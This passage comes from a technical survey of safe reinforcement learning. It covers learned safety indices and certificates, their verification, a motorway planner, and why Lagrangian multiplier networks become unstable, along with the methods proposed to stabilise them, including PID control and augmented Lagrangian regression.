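With $n=0.5$, the condition $\phi\le0$ becomes $d\ge v^2/10$, which is exactly the stopping distance, so every point on the boundary requires the same braking of 5 m/s². With larger exponents, the boundary doesn't follow the stopping-distance curve, and $k$ has to be large enough for the most demanding speed, which makes the index far too strict at other speeds.

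Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for a car with brakes twice as strong. An index with $n=0.5$ and $k=0.23$ recovered the largest feasible set, apart from a small margin due to $\sigma=0.12$. An index with $n=2$ and $k=5$ broke the design rule, and its safe set included states from which the car could not stay inside the set. At 10 m/s, that index requires braking of about 28 m/s² at the boundary, nearly three times what the car can deliver. A barrier function of the form $-d+kv^2$ recovered the whole feasible set at $k=0.05$ and a smaller set at larger $k$.

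The proof behind the design rule assumes that the worst case is the greatest distance at which $\phi\ge0$, so it does not cover exponents below 1. With $n=0.5$, the required braking increases as the car gets closer. The car can stay inside the safe set, but if it starts outside, the index rises even under full braking. This does not matter for the car, because every state outside the set will lead to a constraint violation however hard the car brakes.

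For FAC-SIS, Ma, Liu and colleagues used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the largest feasible set numerically in their simple environment, and plotted it for three headings of the robot. The safe set of the handcrafted index included states from which a violation was unavoidable. The learned safe set contained no such states, but it left out part of the largest feasible set. Ma, Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the three-parameter form of the index and to the influence of reward on training.

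Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, tried to narrow this gap. Their method, SafeMR, adds a penalty on large index parameters to the loss of FAC-SIS:

$$a\,(\sigma+d_{\min})^n+b\,k,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The energy condition tends to push $k$ up, so that the available braking is enough, and the penalty pushes it down, so that the safe set does not become needlessly small. In a simulation of one aircraft avoiding another, the states that SafeMR excluded covered all the truly unsafe ones and took up less space than those excluded by FAC-SIS. A handcrafted index left some unsafe states uncovered.

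In four Safety Gym tasks, SafeMR had no violations after training, and its returns were 8% to 61% higher than those of the best baseline that also had no violations. (The paper lists the smallest gain as 10.2%, but the returns in the same table give 8.1%.) Zheng and colleagues say that the penalty rules out the kind of convergence analysis used for FAC-SIS. The method does not guarantee that the index remains valid under the penalty, although the parameters they checked in one task satisfied the design rule for all three settings of $a$ and $b$.

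### An index and a multiplier network in a motorway planner

SRMPC, the motorway driving system of Fischer and colleagues, uses a safety index and a multiplier network inside a larger planner. Model predictive control plans a short trajectory, carries out its first action and plans again. To run in real time, the planner simplifies the problem around a reference trajectory, usually its previous plan, so it finds only solutions close to that reference. For example, it might keep following a slow lorry because overtaking would require a very different trajectory.

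SRMPC gets a new reference trajectory from a policy trained with a state-dependent multiplier and PPO, a standard on-policy method. The cost comes from the energy condition for a handcrafted index. The planner then refines the trajectory and chooses the final action. Fischer and colleagues tested the policy, the planner and the combination over 1,000 simulated episodes, ending an episode early if the car collided or left the road.

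| Traffic and method | Episodes ending in failure (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Light: policy alone | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Light: planner alone | 62.5 | 24.4 |
| Light: SRMPC | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Dense: policy alone | 54.0 | 22.5 |
| Dense: planner alone | 78.8 | 24.8 |
| Dense: SRMPC | 35.3 | 24.5 |

The combination was clearly safer than either of its parts and drove close to the target speed of 25 m/s. But it failed in more than a fifth of episodes, far more than a valid certificate would allow. Fischer and colleagues state that they did not formally prove that their index met the requirements, and its definition gives reason to doubt that it did. The index ignores the forward closing speed of vehicles in other lanes, so it jumps when the car moves into a slower vehicle's lane and can go from negative to positive in a single step.

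SRMPC weakens the condition further by constraining a discounted sum of costs. A step that meets the energy condition with room to spare can have a cost as low as −0.1, so unless the discount factor is zero, as in SSAC, about ten safe steps can offset a violation of 1. The final planner does not enforce the index, and can relax its own collision constraints for a penalty. The experiment is therefore evidence that a learned policy can provide a planner with better starting points, but it is weak evidence about certificates or state-dependent multipliers. During training, the policy failed less than half as often as plain PPO, but Fischer and colleagues did not test a scalar multiplier.

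### Learned and verified certificates

A certificate proves safety only if a suitable action exists in every state of the safe set, but FAC-SIS minimises an average loss over sampled states. Even if that loss is zero, violations may occur between the samples or in regions the agent never visited. This is a serious objection, because the reason to prefer a certificate to a cost critic is that it can prove safety. Without that proof, the safety index is another learned estimate of danger, though one with a useful built-in form.

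One response is to sample more widely. Ma, Liu and colleagues divided the states and actions of their environment into a fine grid and searched for states where no action met the energy condition. For each of three ranges of starting positions, these states overlapped only slightly with those the agent had visited. The search was practical only because the environment was simple.

Sampling can also bound the remaining risk. If $N$ independent samples contain no violation, one can be 95% confident that violating states make up less than about $3/N$ of the sampled distribution. The 100 clean trajectories for the design-rule index therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%. They do not show that it is better than the learned index, which had one failure. With 10,000 clean samples the bound falls to 0.03%, but an agent that acts 100 times a second visits 360,000 states in an hour,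 and 0.03% of those is 108. The bound also does not apply if the agent reaches states that the samples did not represent.

Yang and colleagues describe a more targeted method, by Liu and others, in which one component searches for states where the actuators cannot deliver what a neural barrier function requires, and another retrains the function to eliminate these failures. A search that finds no more counterexamples is stronger evidence than random sampling, but it is a proof only if the search is exhaustive.

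Checking the energy condition at sampled points can prove that it holds between them if one knows how quickly its value can change. If the condition holds with a margin $m$ at a grid point, and its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it holds everywhere within $m/L$ of that point. The number of grid points needed to cover the whole safe set this way grows exponentially with the state dimension, as in grid-based reachability.

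Verification tools check whole regions of states at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear functions that lie above and below the nonlinear expressions in the barrier condition. If these bounds show that even the worst value in a region meets the condition, every state in that region does. The method handled much larger networks than earlier tools based on logical solvers and outperformed them on a range of benchmarks. This answers the objection for systems whose dynamics are known well enough to bound. FAC-SIS is meant for systems with unknown dynamics, where a verifier would have to use a learned model and its proof would be only as reliable as that model.

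For an index with three parameters, the design rule provides a proof that anyone can check with a calculator, as long as the rule's assumptions hold. FAC-SIS could search only among parameters that satisfy the rule. The results suggest that this would reduce performance only slightly, since the design-rule index had a tracking error about 2% higher than the learned index.

Even a verified certificate proves only that a safe action exists, and a policy trained with a multiplier network may not choose it. Zhao and colleagues therefore check each action before the robot carries it out. If a simulator predicts that the action would break the energy condition, their algorithm searches outwards from it in several directions, doubling its step until it reaches safe actions. It then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions more precisely and picks the safe action closest to the original.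 In Safety Gym, the method had no violations, even during training, and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so Ma, Liu and colleagues could not use it as a baseline in their road junction task.

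## Why learned multiplier functions are unstable

FAC, SSAC and RCRL train their multiplier networks by dual ascent. Ma and colleagues list oscillation and sensitivity to the network's updates as unsolved problems in FAC. Some causes of this instability also affect a scalar multiplier, while others arise only because many states share one network's weights.

### A price that arrives late

Dual ascent raises the multiplier as long as a violation lasts, so the multiplier peaks when the violation ends. The agent then becomes overly cautious, and the multiplier comes down only after a period of slack. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares this to a controller that responds only to the accumulated error. In one of its tests, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

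A one-step problem shows the mechanism. An agent picks a speed $a$ with reward $-(a-1)^2/2$ and cost $a$, and the limit is 0.5, so the correct multiplier is 0.5. If the speed and the multiplier both follow their gradients continuously, then

$$\dot a=1-a-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(a-0.5),$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate relative to the policy's. The excess speed $e=a-0.5$ therefore obeys

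$$\ddot e+\dot e+\alpha e=0,$$

which is the equation of a damped spring. If $\alpha$ is at most 1/4, the excess dies away smoothly. With $\alpha=1$, starting from $a=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the multiplier climbs to 0.65 and the speed drops to 0.42 before both return to 0.5.

A slow multiplier avoids the overshoot but leaves violations uncorrected for longer. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs rely on a slow multiplier, which may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. When each state has its own multiplier, the same learning rate must also suit every state. If a unit of speed counts as $c$ toward the constraint instead of 1, the last term of the equation becomes $\alpha c^2e$. At $\alpha=0.2$, a state with $c=1$ settles smoothly, but a state with $c=2$ oscillates.

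A multiplier of zero also responds late, because it doesn't affect the policy until after the next violation. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, call the result constraint drift. They fitted a curve to 100 noisy observations, requiring that it never slope downwards and using a separate multiplier at each of 200 points. When they checked the slope at 10,000 points, only 2 of 100 training runs had ended without a violation. The violations were small, and drift may not explain all of them, because some may have fallen between the 200 training points. A multiplier network can't have caused them, because the experiment didn't use one.

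The most systematic recent measurements of sensitivity also concern scalar multipliers. In an expanded version of their 2025 study, Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks using 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per value. The multiplier that brought the average cost to a limit of 25 varied from task to task. In one navigation task, agents trained with the value chosen for this limit had an average cost of 4.75, although part of the difference may be due to smoothing of the measured curves. The best way to set the multiplier also depended on the cost limit, even within a single task.

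In the four navigation tasks of the 2025 study by Spoor and colleagues, dual ascent oscillated but still did at least as well as the best fixed multiplier. They did not test multiplier networks, so their results cannot show how much instability a network adds.

### What a shared network adds

Let $v(x)=V_c^\pi(x)-d$ be the violation at state $x$, with negative values for slack, and let $\rho(x)$ now be the share of training samples that fall in $x$. FAC's gradient step changes the network's weights $\xi$ by

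$$\Delta\xi=\eta\sum_{x'}\rho(x')\,v(x')\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(x').$$

A small change in the weights moves the multiplier at $x$ by approximately $\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(x)^\top\Delta\xi$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\Delta\lambda(x)\approx\eta\sum_{x'}\rho(x')\,v(x')\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(x)^\top\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(x').$$

The inner product $K(x,x')$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the multipliers at $x$ and $x'$ respond to a change in the weights. If each state has its own separate multiplier, $K(x,x')$ is 1 when $x=x'$ and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to ordinary dual ascent.

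Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient ascent on the weights is not true dual ascent on the multiplier function, because the network distorts the step. In the formula, $K(x,x)$ changes the effective learning rate at each state, so a rate that suits one state can make the multiplier overshoot at another. The terms with $x'\ne x$ also distort the step, because they let a violation in one state change the multiplier in another.

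Suppose training samples two states, A and B, equally often. The step size is 1, the similarity $K(A,B)$ is 0.8, and $K(A,A)=K(B,B)=1$. State A violates the limit by 0.4, and state B has slack of 0.1.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Change in $\lambda$, separate multipliers | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Change in $\lambda$, shared network | +0.16 | +0.11 |

For B, the shared update is $\tfrac12(0.8\times0.4-0.1)=0.11$. The penalty in B rises although B is safe, because A's violation outweighs B's slack.

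The average change across the two states is 0.135 with the network and 0.075 with separate multipliers. The network also reduces the difference between the two changes from 0.25 to 0.05. It therefore changes the average penalty faster but learns the differences between states more slowly.

This imbalance grows with the number of similar states. With 100 equally sampled states and a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, the general level of the multipliers responds to the average violation about 400 times as fast as each state's multiplier responds to the difference between that state's violation and the average. Early in training, the network therefore behaves much like a scalar multiplier. A learning rate high enough to separate the states quickly may make the general level overshoot.

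The network's size matters for the same reason. Wiedemann and colleagues cite Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), who found that, for classifiers with many constraints, a multiplier network with too little capacity effectively enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one. But in *Learning Samples Importance* (2026), which trains a network to predict multipliers for data samples, larger networks approximated the multipliers much better but had a larger generalisation error.

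If both states are feasible and the network can represent the correct multipliers, the coupling need not change where training ends, though it may make the path there longer and less direct. The correct multipliers are still a fixed point of the update, provided that the output layer clips negative values to zero.

### Spillover from infeasible states

An infeasible state makes the distortion permanent. Suppose A is infeasible and its violation stays at 0.4 whatever the agent does. B's multiplier then changes by $\tfrac12(0.32+v(B))$ per update, so it stops rising only when B has slack of 0.32. At that point, A's multiplier still grows by 0.072 per update.

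Suppose that at speed $a$ in B, the reward is $-(a-1)^2/2$ and the cost is $0.4a$, with a limit of 0.5. The reward is highest at a speed of 1, where the cost is 0.4. This is 0.1 below the limit, so the correct multiplier is zero. If the similarity stays at 0.8, B's multiplier rises to 1.375 and the speed falls to 0.45. The agent loses about 0.15 of reward in B, and neither state becomes safer.

A lower cost limit can make B's multiplier grow forever along with A's. If costs are never negative, the slack in any state is at most $d$. With $d=0.1$, B can never have the slack of 0.32 needed to prevent this growth. Any similarity above 0.25 is enough to cause it, since $0.25\times0.4=0.1$. A detector based on large multipliers would then label B infeasible, although the agent can easily satisfy the limit there.

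Zhang and colleagues plotted the multipliers of a FAC-style network, trained with $d=0.1$, across a navigation arena. When the agent moved fast, the network output high multipliers almost everywhere. Spillover would produce this pattern, but poor extrapolation could also be the cause, because the agent had rarely moved that fast in training.

Safe states can also lower the multiplier of a hazardous one, even if the network can distinguish them. If only a tenth of the samples come from A, its multiplier changes by $0.1\times0.4-0.9\times0.8\times0.1=-0.032$, so the penalty in A falls while A still violates the limit. A scalar multiplier does worst on rare hazards, so a network that generalises too broadly can bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

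### Penalties that fade when the data change

When a shared network outputs the multipliers, a state's multiplier can change even while that state is missing from the data, whereas a separately stored multiplier would stay the same. Suppose states A and B both have multipliers of 0.5, and the agent learns to avoid A, so that every new sample comes from B. If B's slack stays at 0.1, each update lowers B's multiplier by 0.1 and, through the shared weights, A's by 0.08. After five updates, B's multiplier is zero and A's is only 0.1, although A is as dangerous as before. If the policy later drifts back towards A, the penalty there will have only a fifth of its original strength.

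Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing what it learned earlier when its training data change. Their experiments compare complete training methods, so they do not show how much of the instability comes from forgetting.

A replay buffer slows the process because it keeps old samples from A, but its capacity is limited. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the buffer held 2 million transitions and training ran for 4 million steps, so by the end the buffer contained nothing from the first half. On-policy methods use only fresh experience, so they have no old samples to slow the process.

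A multiplier that has shrunk toward zero may also be slow to grow again, depending on how the network keeps its output nonnegative. If the network squares an unrestricted number $z$ to get $\lambda=z^2$, the gradient of $\lambda$ with respect to $z$ is $2z$, which vanishes at zero. *An implicit gradient-descent procedure for minimax problems* (2019) warns that such multipliers may fail to leave zero when their constraints become active again.

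For example, with a violation of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, an ordinary multiplier needs 13 updates to rise from zero to 0.5. A squared multiplier needs 86 updates to reach 0.5 from one millionth, and it never moves if it starts at exactly zero.

### Errors in the cost critic

The multiplier responds to the critic's estimate of the violation, so a persistent error in the estimate becomes a persistent error in the policy. In the speed problem above, if the critic underestimates the cost by 0.1, the multiplier settles at 0.4 and the speed at 0.6, where the estimated cost equals the limit of 0.5. If the critic overestimates by the same amount, the agent slows to 0.4.

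*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists biased value estimates as a weakness of the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic and of all off-policy methods. FAC is also based on soft actor-critic. Small biases can build up because each training target includes the critic's estimate for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 0.01 in every target can raise the estimated cost by as much as 1.

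Zhang and colleagues deliberately bias their cost estimates upward, training two cost critics and using the larger estimate to avoid underestimating risk. If both critics were correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the larger estimate would still be too high by 0.056 on average, more than half the cost limit of 0.1 in their experiments.

### Costs that can never be negative

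With nonnegative costs and a limit of zero, the violation $v(x)$ equals the cost value itself. If the multipliers are separate and the cost values exact, each update is

$$\Delta\lambda(x)=\eta\,\rho(x)\,V_c^\pi(x)\ge0,$$

so the multiplier works like a ratchet. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem for a scalar multiplier. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, describe it again for teams of robots.

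The speed problem becomes one of this kind if the cost is only the excess over 0.5, $\max\{a-0.5,\,0\}$, and the limit is zero. With $\alpha=1$, the multiplier rises to 0.65 as before, but now it stays there. With $\alpha=10$, it stays at 1.70, more than three times the value needed.

Without slack, Slater's condition also fails, so the earlier bound on a correct multiplier no longer applies. That bound is the reward lost by choosing a safer action, divided by that action's slack. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for the sum of all the multipliers in a convex problem. If the slack is at most $d$, the bound is at least 10 times the lost reward at $d=0.1$ and at least 100 times at $d=0.01$, and there is no bound at $d=0$.

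Without slack, the dual problem also has no single best multiplier to return to. In the speed problem, every $\lambda\ge0.5$ gives the same best speed and the same dual value. A multiplier above 0.5 is harmless if the agent always takes exactly the best action, but it can cause harm when the agent explores, as agents usually do.

Suppose the agent's actual speed varies randomly by up to 0.1 on either side of the speed it chooses. The agent can then avoid all violations only by choosing 0.4 or less. For any finite multiplier, however, its best choice is slightly above 0.4, because going just over 0.4 adds almost no expected penalty. Some violations therefore remain, so the multiplier never stops rising.

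With a shared network, multipliers can also ratchet up in states where nothing goes wrong. If state B has a cost value of zero but positive similarity to state A, every violation in A still raises B's multiplier, and no state has slack to lower it. If the similarity is negative, a violation in A lowers B's multiplier regardless of whether B is safe. A critic that wrongly predicts a cost of 0.01 in a perfectly safe state also raises the multiplier there at every update.

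Constraining a quantity that can be negative can avoid the ratchet. RCRL's safety value is negative for a car with room to spare, so dual ascent lowers the multiplier there. Zhang and colleagues keep the nonnegative cost value but relax the limit from zero to 0.1 in their experiments, which allows slack of up to 0.1, though their stated reason is to prevent overly conservative policies.

### When multipliers grow large

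Infeasible states, spillover and the ratchet can all make multipliers very large, which disrupts policy training. So and Fan point out that the cost part of the policy gradient grows in proportion to $\lambda$ while the agent still violates the constraint. A policy learning rate that worked early in training may then be too high.

For example, let the reward be $-(a-1)^2/2$ and the cost $a^2$, and let the policy take gradient steps of size 0.01. Each step multiplies the distance from the best action by

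$$1-0.01\,(1+2\lambda).$$

Once $\lambda$ exceeds 99.5, this factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the best action by more than the last. The policy diverges even if the multiplier stays fixed from then on.

With a multiplier network, one state can also dominate the policy update. If one state in a batch of 256 has a multiplier of 300 and the other 255 each have a multiplier of 0.5, that one state accounts for 70% of the total weight on cost. Because the states share the policy's weights too, reducing the cost in that state may worsen the policy elsewhere, and if the state is infeasible, no update can remove its violation.

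Bohez and colleagues divided the objective by $1+\lambda$, which keeps the gradient from growing. But So and Fan observe that this division makes the reward term vanish when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda=300$, the reward has a weight of only 1/301, so the agent learns almost nothing about its task in that state. If the multiplier can never fall, the problem gets worse as training goes on.

Experiments with strict limits fit this account. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym with a cost limit of 0 instead of the usual 25. The methods failed to earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. Zhang, So and colleagues also report that with a zero limit, the performance of Lagrangian methods drops sharply during training, and some runs end with poor policies or never converge.

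## Methods for stabilising multiplier networks

Most methods for stabilising a multiplier were developed for scalar multipliers, and each addresses only one cause of instability. Slower updates and feedback control reduce overshoot, while caps and rescaling address multipliers that have grown too large. Zhang and colleagues instead train the network by regression to reduce interference between states that share weights.

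### Delays, late starts and caps

Ma and colleagues update FAC's multiplier network a third as often as its policy. In the one-step speed problem of the previous section, this divides the multiplier's relative learning rate $\alpha$ by three. A rate of 0.6, at which the speed oscillates, becomes 0.2, at which it settles smoothly. Slowing the multiplier much further makes violations last longer. The slowest-decaying part of the excess speed takes 2.5 units of time to halve at $\alpha=0.2$ and 13 at $\alpha=0.05$.

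FAC's learning rates partly undo the delay. The policy's rate falls from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ during training, while the multiplier's falls only from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Adjusted for the update intervals, the multiplier's rate begins at about 0.6 times the policy's and ends at 1.7 times, which may be one reason the oscillations persisted.

FAC also leaves the multiplier untrained until predicted costs approach the limit. This keeps the errors of an untrained critic out of the multiplier, but it has no effect later in training. Bohez and colleagues instead start their scalar multiplier at its maximum, because their constraint requires the robot to perform its task, which a new policy cannot do. They keep the multiplier positive by learning $\log\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, and they restrict it to a fixed range. Without the lower bound, the multiplier could fall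 so close to zero that it would barely increase after a new violation, because the gradient with respect to $\log\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$.

A cap on the multiplier stops the endless growth that infeasible states cause, but it may leave violations in feasible states that need a higher multiplier. In a shared network, a cap can also stop spillover between states. In the earlier example, infeasible state A had a constant violation of 0.4, state B was safe, and an update in one state had 0.8 of its effect in the other. Once A's output reaches a hard cap, its gradient is zero, and B's slack lowers both multipliers. A's gradient raises them again only when A's output is below the cap, which is only part of the time. When B has slack of 0.1, its multiplier falls by an average of 0.018 per update until it reaches zero.

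### Rescaling the policy objective

Large multipliers also make the policy's steps too large, and dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ treats this symptom. In the earlier example with reward $-(a-1)^2/2$, cost $a^2$ and a step size of 0.01, the policy diverged once $\lambda$ exceeded 99.5. After the division, each step multiplies the distance from the best action by

$$1-0.01\,\frac{1+2\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

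which lies between 0.98 and 0.99 for every $\lambda\ge0$. The division also limits how far one state can dominate a batch. In the earlier batch of 256 states, it cuts the share of the one with a multiplier of 300 from 70% of the total weight on cost to about 1%.

Rescaling does not change the multiplier's updates, so the multiplier can still overshoot or grow. Rescaling also almost removes the reward from the objective wherever the multiplier is large, a drawback that So and Fan identified.

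### Feedback control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as the output of a controller whose job is to hold the cost at its limit. With $\delta=C(\pi)-d$ for the violation, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{K_P\,\delta+K_I\!\int\!\delta\,dt+K_D\,\dot\delta,\ 0\Big\}.$$

Plain dual ascent has only the integral term, which accumulates past violations. The proportional term responds to the present violation, and the derivative term to its rate of change.

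In the speed problem, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the equation for the excess speed $e$ to

$$\ddot e+(1+\beta)\,\dot e+\alpha e=0,$$

so it adds damping without slowing the multiplier down. With $\alpha=1$, any $\beta$ of at least 1 prevents oscillation. With $\beta=1$ and a starting speed of 1, the multiplier equals its correct value of 0.5 from the outset, though only because the numbers happen to match.

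Adding a derivative term of strength $\kappa$ without a proportional term changes the equation to $(1+\kappa)\ddot e+\dot e+\alpha e=0$, which makes oscillation more likely. At $\alpha=0.2$, a multiplier that settles smoothly without the derivative term oscillates once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.25. Stooke and colleagues note that the derivative term can act predictively but warn that it may be prone to instability.

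For an equality constraint $g=0$ and exact gradients, the proportional term is equivalent to an older device, the quadratic penalty, which adds $\tfrac c2 g^2$ to the Lagrangian. The penalty's gradient is $c\,g\nabla g$, so the effective multiplier is $\lambda+cg$, exactly as with a proportional term of strength $c$. "Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" concludes that the penalty introduces an extra second-derivative term that the PID method avoids, but the term is present in both methods. In the PID version, it is inside the multiplier.

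The evidence that PID control improves results is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results in Safety Gym at the time with it. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and a standard scalar Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. On one navigation task, the PID method had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile cost (83 against 64).

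The integral can also grow very fast if the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) therefore replaces the running sum with a weighted average,

$$I\leftarrow I+w\,(\delta-I),$$

which levels off at the size of the violation. But such an average also fades to zero when the violation does, so it cannot sustain a positive price at the limit. In the speed problem, if the proportional and integral gains add up to $K$, the speed settles at $0.5/(1+K)$ above the limit. At $K=9$, the permanent excess is 0.05.

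*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives a scalar controller an estimate of the disturbances that act on the cost, and shows that the classic and PID updates have the form of special cases of its method. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) address another source of abrupt changes in the multiplier. For a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best response jumps between zero and the cap. Their method searches numerically for a less extreme response. None of these controllers addresses interference between states, which does not arise with a scalar multiplier.

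### Training a dual network by regression

Supervised dual learning trains a multiplier network to match a target value for each input, rather than updating it in the direction given by gradient ascent. Park and Van Hentenryck (2022) developed such a method in *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization* for users who must solve many similar problems quickly, such as setting the output of power stations as demand changes.

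An instance $x$, such as the current demand, determines the objective and the constraints $g_x(y)\le0$. One network maps $x$ to a solution $y$, and a second, the dual network, maps it to the multipliers $\mu(x)$. The instance therefore has the same role as the state in reinforcement learning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Freeze the dual network and train the solution network to minimise an augmented Lagrangian, which adds $\rho/2$ times the squared violations to the usual weighted constraints.
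2. Make a frozen copy $\mu_k$ of the dual network and compute the target $\max\{\mu_k(x)+\rho\,g_x(y),\,0\}$ for each instance.
3. Train the dual network to reproduce these targets.
4. Raise the penalty factor $\rho$, up to a cap, if the largest violation has not shrunk enough since the previous round.

Park and Van Hentenryck tested the method on convex quadratic problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. Its solutions were on average 0.18% from the optimal value, and the largest inequality violation in each instance averaged 0.001. For a network trained with fixed penalties, the figures were 0.68% and 0.030. On a harder problem with binary variables, the method had an average gap of 0.14% and took 0.004 seconds per solution, while a conventional augmented Lagrangian solver had an average gap of 0.12% and took 129 seconds.

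The overview *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes an application to power grids that must keep working if a generator or a line fails. These problems lack much of what destabilises a multiplier network in reinforcement learning. A formula gives the constraint values, so there are no critic errors, and the mix of instances does not change as the solutions improve, so no instance drops out of the data.

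The good results may not be due to regression, because the method also used a quadratic penalty. Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Constrained Optimization with Deep Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, provide some evidence that the penalty matters more. They trained a dual network by gradient ascent, without regression, and used a solver to find the best solution for the predicted multipliers. Training was extremely slow without a penalty, but adding one and recasting the inequalities as simple bounds reduced the average error in the equality constraints almost to the fifth decimal place.

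The penalty factor in that experiment started at 10 and grew by 5% in each of 200 passes through the data, reaching more than 160,000. The two versions also used different optimisers and learning rates, each chosen because it worked best, so the penalty was not the only difference between them.

### The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network

Zhang and colleagues apply the quadratic penalty and the regression to pointwise constraints in reinforcement learning. They call their method the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM). Let $F(s)=V_c^\pi(s)-d$ be the amount by which the cost value exceeds the limit. A slack variable $p(s)\ge0$ turns the constraint $F(s)\le0$ into the equation $F(s)+p(s)=0$, and the augmented Lagrangian, which the policy and the slack minimise, is

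$$-J(\pi)+\mathbb E_s\Big[\lambda(s)\big(F(s)+p(s)\big)+\tfrac\rho2\big(F(s)+p(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

For a given policy, this is a quadratic function of $p(s)$ in each state, with its minimum at

$$p(s)=\max\Big\{-\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}-F(s),\ 0\Big\}.$$

Substituting this value and completing the square removes the slack variable:

$$-J(\pi)+\frac1{2\rho}\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\}^2-\lambda(s)^2\Big].$$

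The derivative of the second term with respect to $F(s)$ is $\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\}$, so this is the weight that the policy update gives to cost in state $s$. With $\lambda(s)=0.5$ and $\rho=2$, a violation of 0.1 immediately raises the weight to 0.7, slack of 0.1 lowers it to 0.3, and slack of 0.25 or more reduces it to zero. The method amounts to proportional-integral control in every state, because the multiplier reflects past violations and the penalty responds to the present one.

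When the policy has minimised this objective, it satisfies the ordinary stationarity condition with $\max\{\lambda+\rho F,0\}$ in place of $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues therefore use this value as the next target and minimise

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\big(\lambda_w(s)-\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda_w(s)+\rho F(s),\,0\},$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient does not pass through the target.

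The penalty factor follows a schedule. After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes

$$v=\sqrt{\mathbb E_s\big[\max\{F(s),-\lambda(s)/\rho\}^2\big]},$$

which is zero only if every sampled state meets the limit and has a zero multiplier wherever there is slack. If $v>1/\rho$, the algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. Starting from 1, it would take at least 162 multiplier updates to reach this cap.

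Zhang and colleagues justify the cap by saying that a large enough finite $\rho$ recovers the exact constrained solution, but this holds only if the multipliers are correct. In the speed problem, a multiplier of zero with $\rho=5$ leaves the speed 0.083 above its limit, while the correct multiplier of 0.5 keeps the speed within its limit at any $\rho$.

The practical version, SAC-ALaM, builds on soft actor-critic. It has a policy, two reward critics, two cost critics and a multiplier network, plus slowly changing copies of the four critics. To estimate $F(s)$, it draws five actions from the current policy, takes the larger of the two cost predictions for each action, and averages these maxima. The multiplier network receives five gradient steps after every 200 policy updates, at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, so it nominally changes 400 times more slowly than the policy. This delay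 is far longer than in FAC.

SAC-ALaM retains some weaknesses of earlier methods. Like FAC, it applies each state's own multiplier to the action taken there, although that action also affects the constraints of earlier states. The penalty responds to errors in the cost critics as well as to real violations. At $\rho=5$, a critic error of 0.1 immediately changes the effective multiplier by 0.5.

### A fixed target and a moving one

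The regression step has a subtle problem as printed. Wherever the target is positive, it differs from the current output by exactly $\rho F(s)$, so a gradient step on the squared error changes the weights by

$$2\beta\rho\,\mathbb E_s\big[F(s)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. This is ordinary gradient ascent on the multiplier, multiplied by $2\rho$. The two rules differ in direction only where the target is zero.

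Regression becomes a different method if the target stays fixed for several steps. Park and Van Hentenryck keep it fixed by using a frozen copy of the network. The SAC-ALaM algorithm, as printed, instead recomputes the target from the current network at each of its five steps.

In the two-state example, state A violates its limit by 0.4, state B has slack of 0.1, both multipliers start at 0.5, and $\rho=1$. The table gives the total change in each multiplier while the policy stays the same, with the step size chosen so that the first step matches the earlier example.

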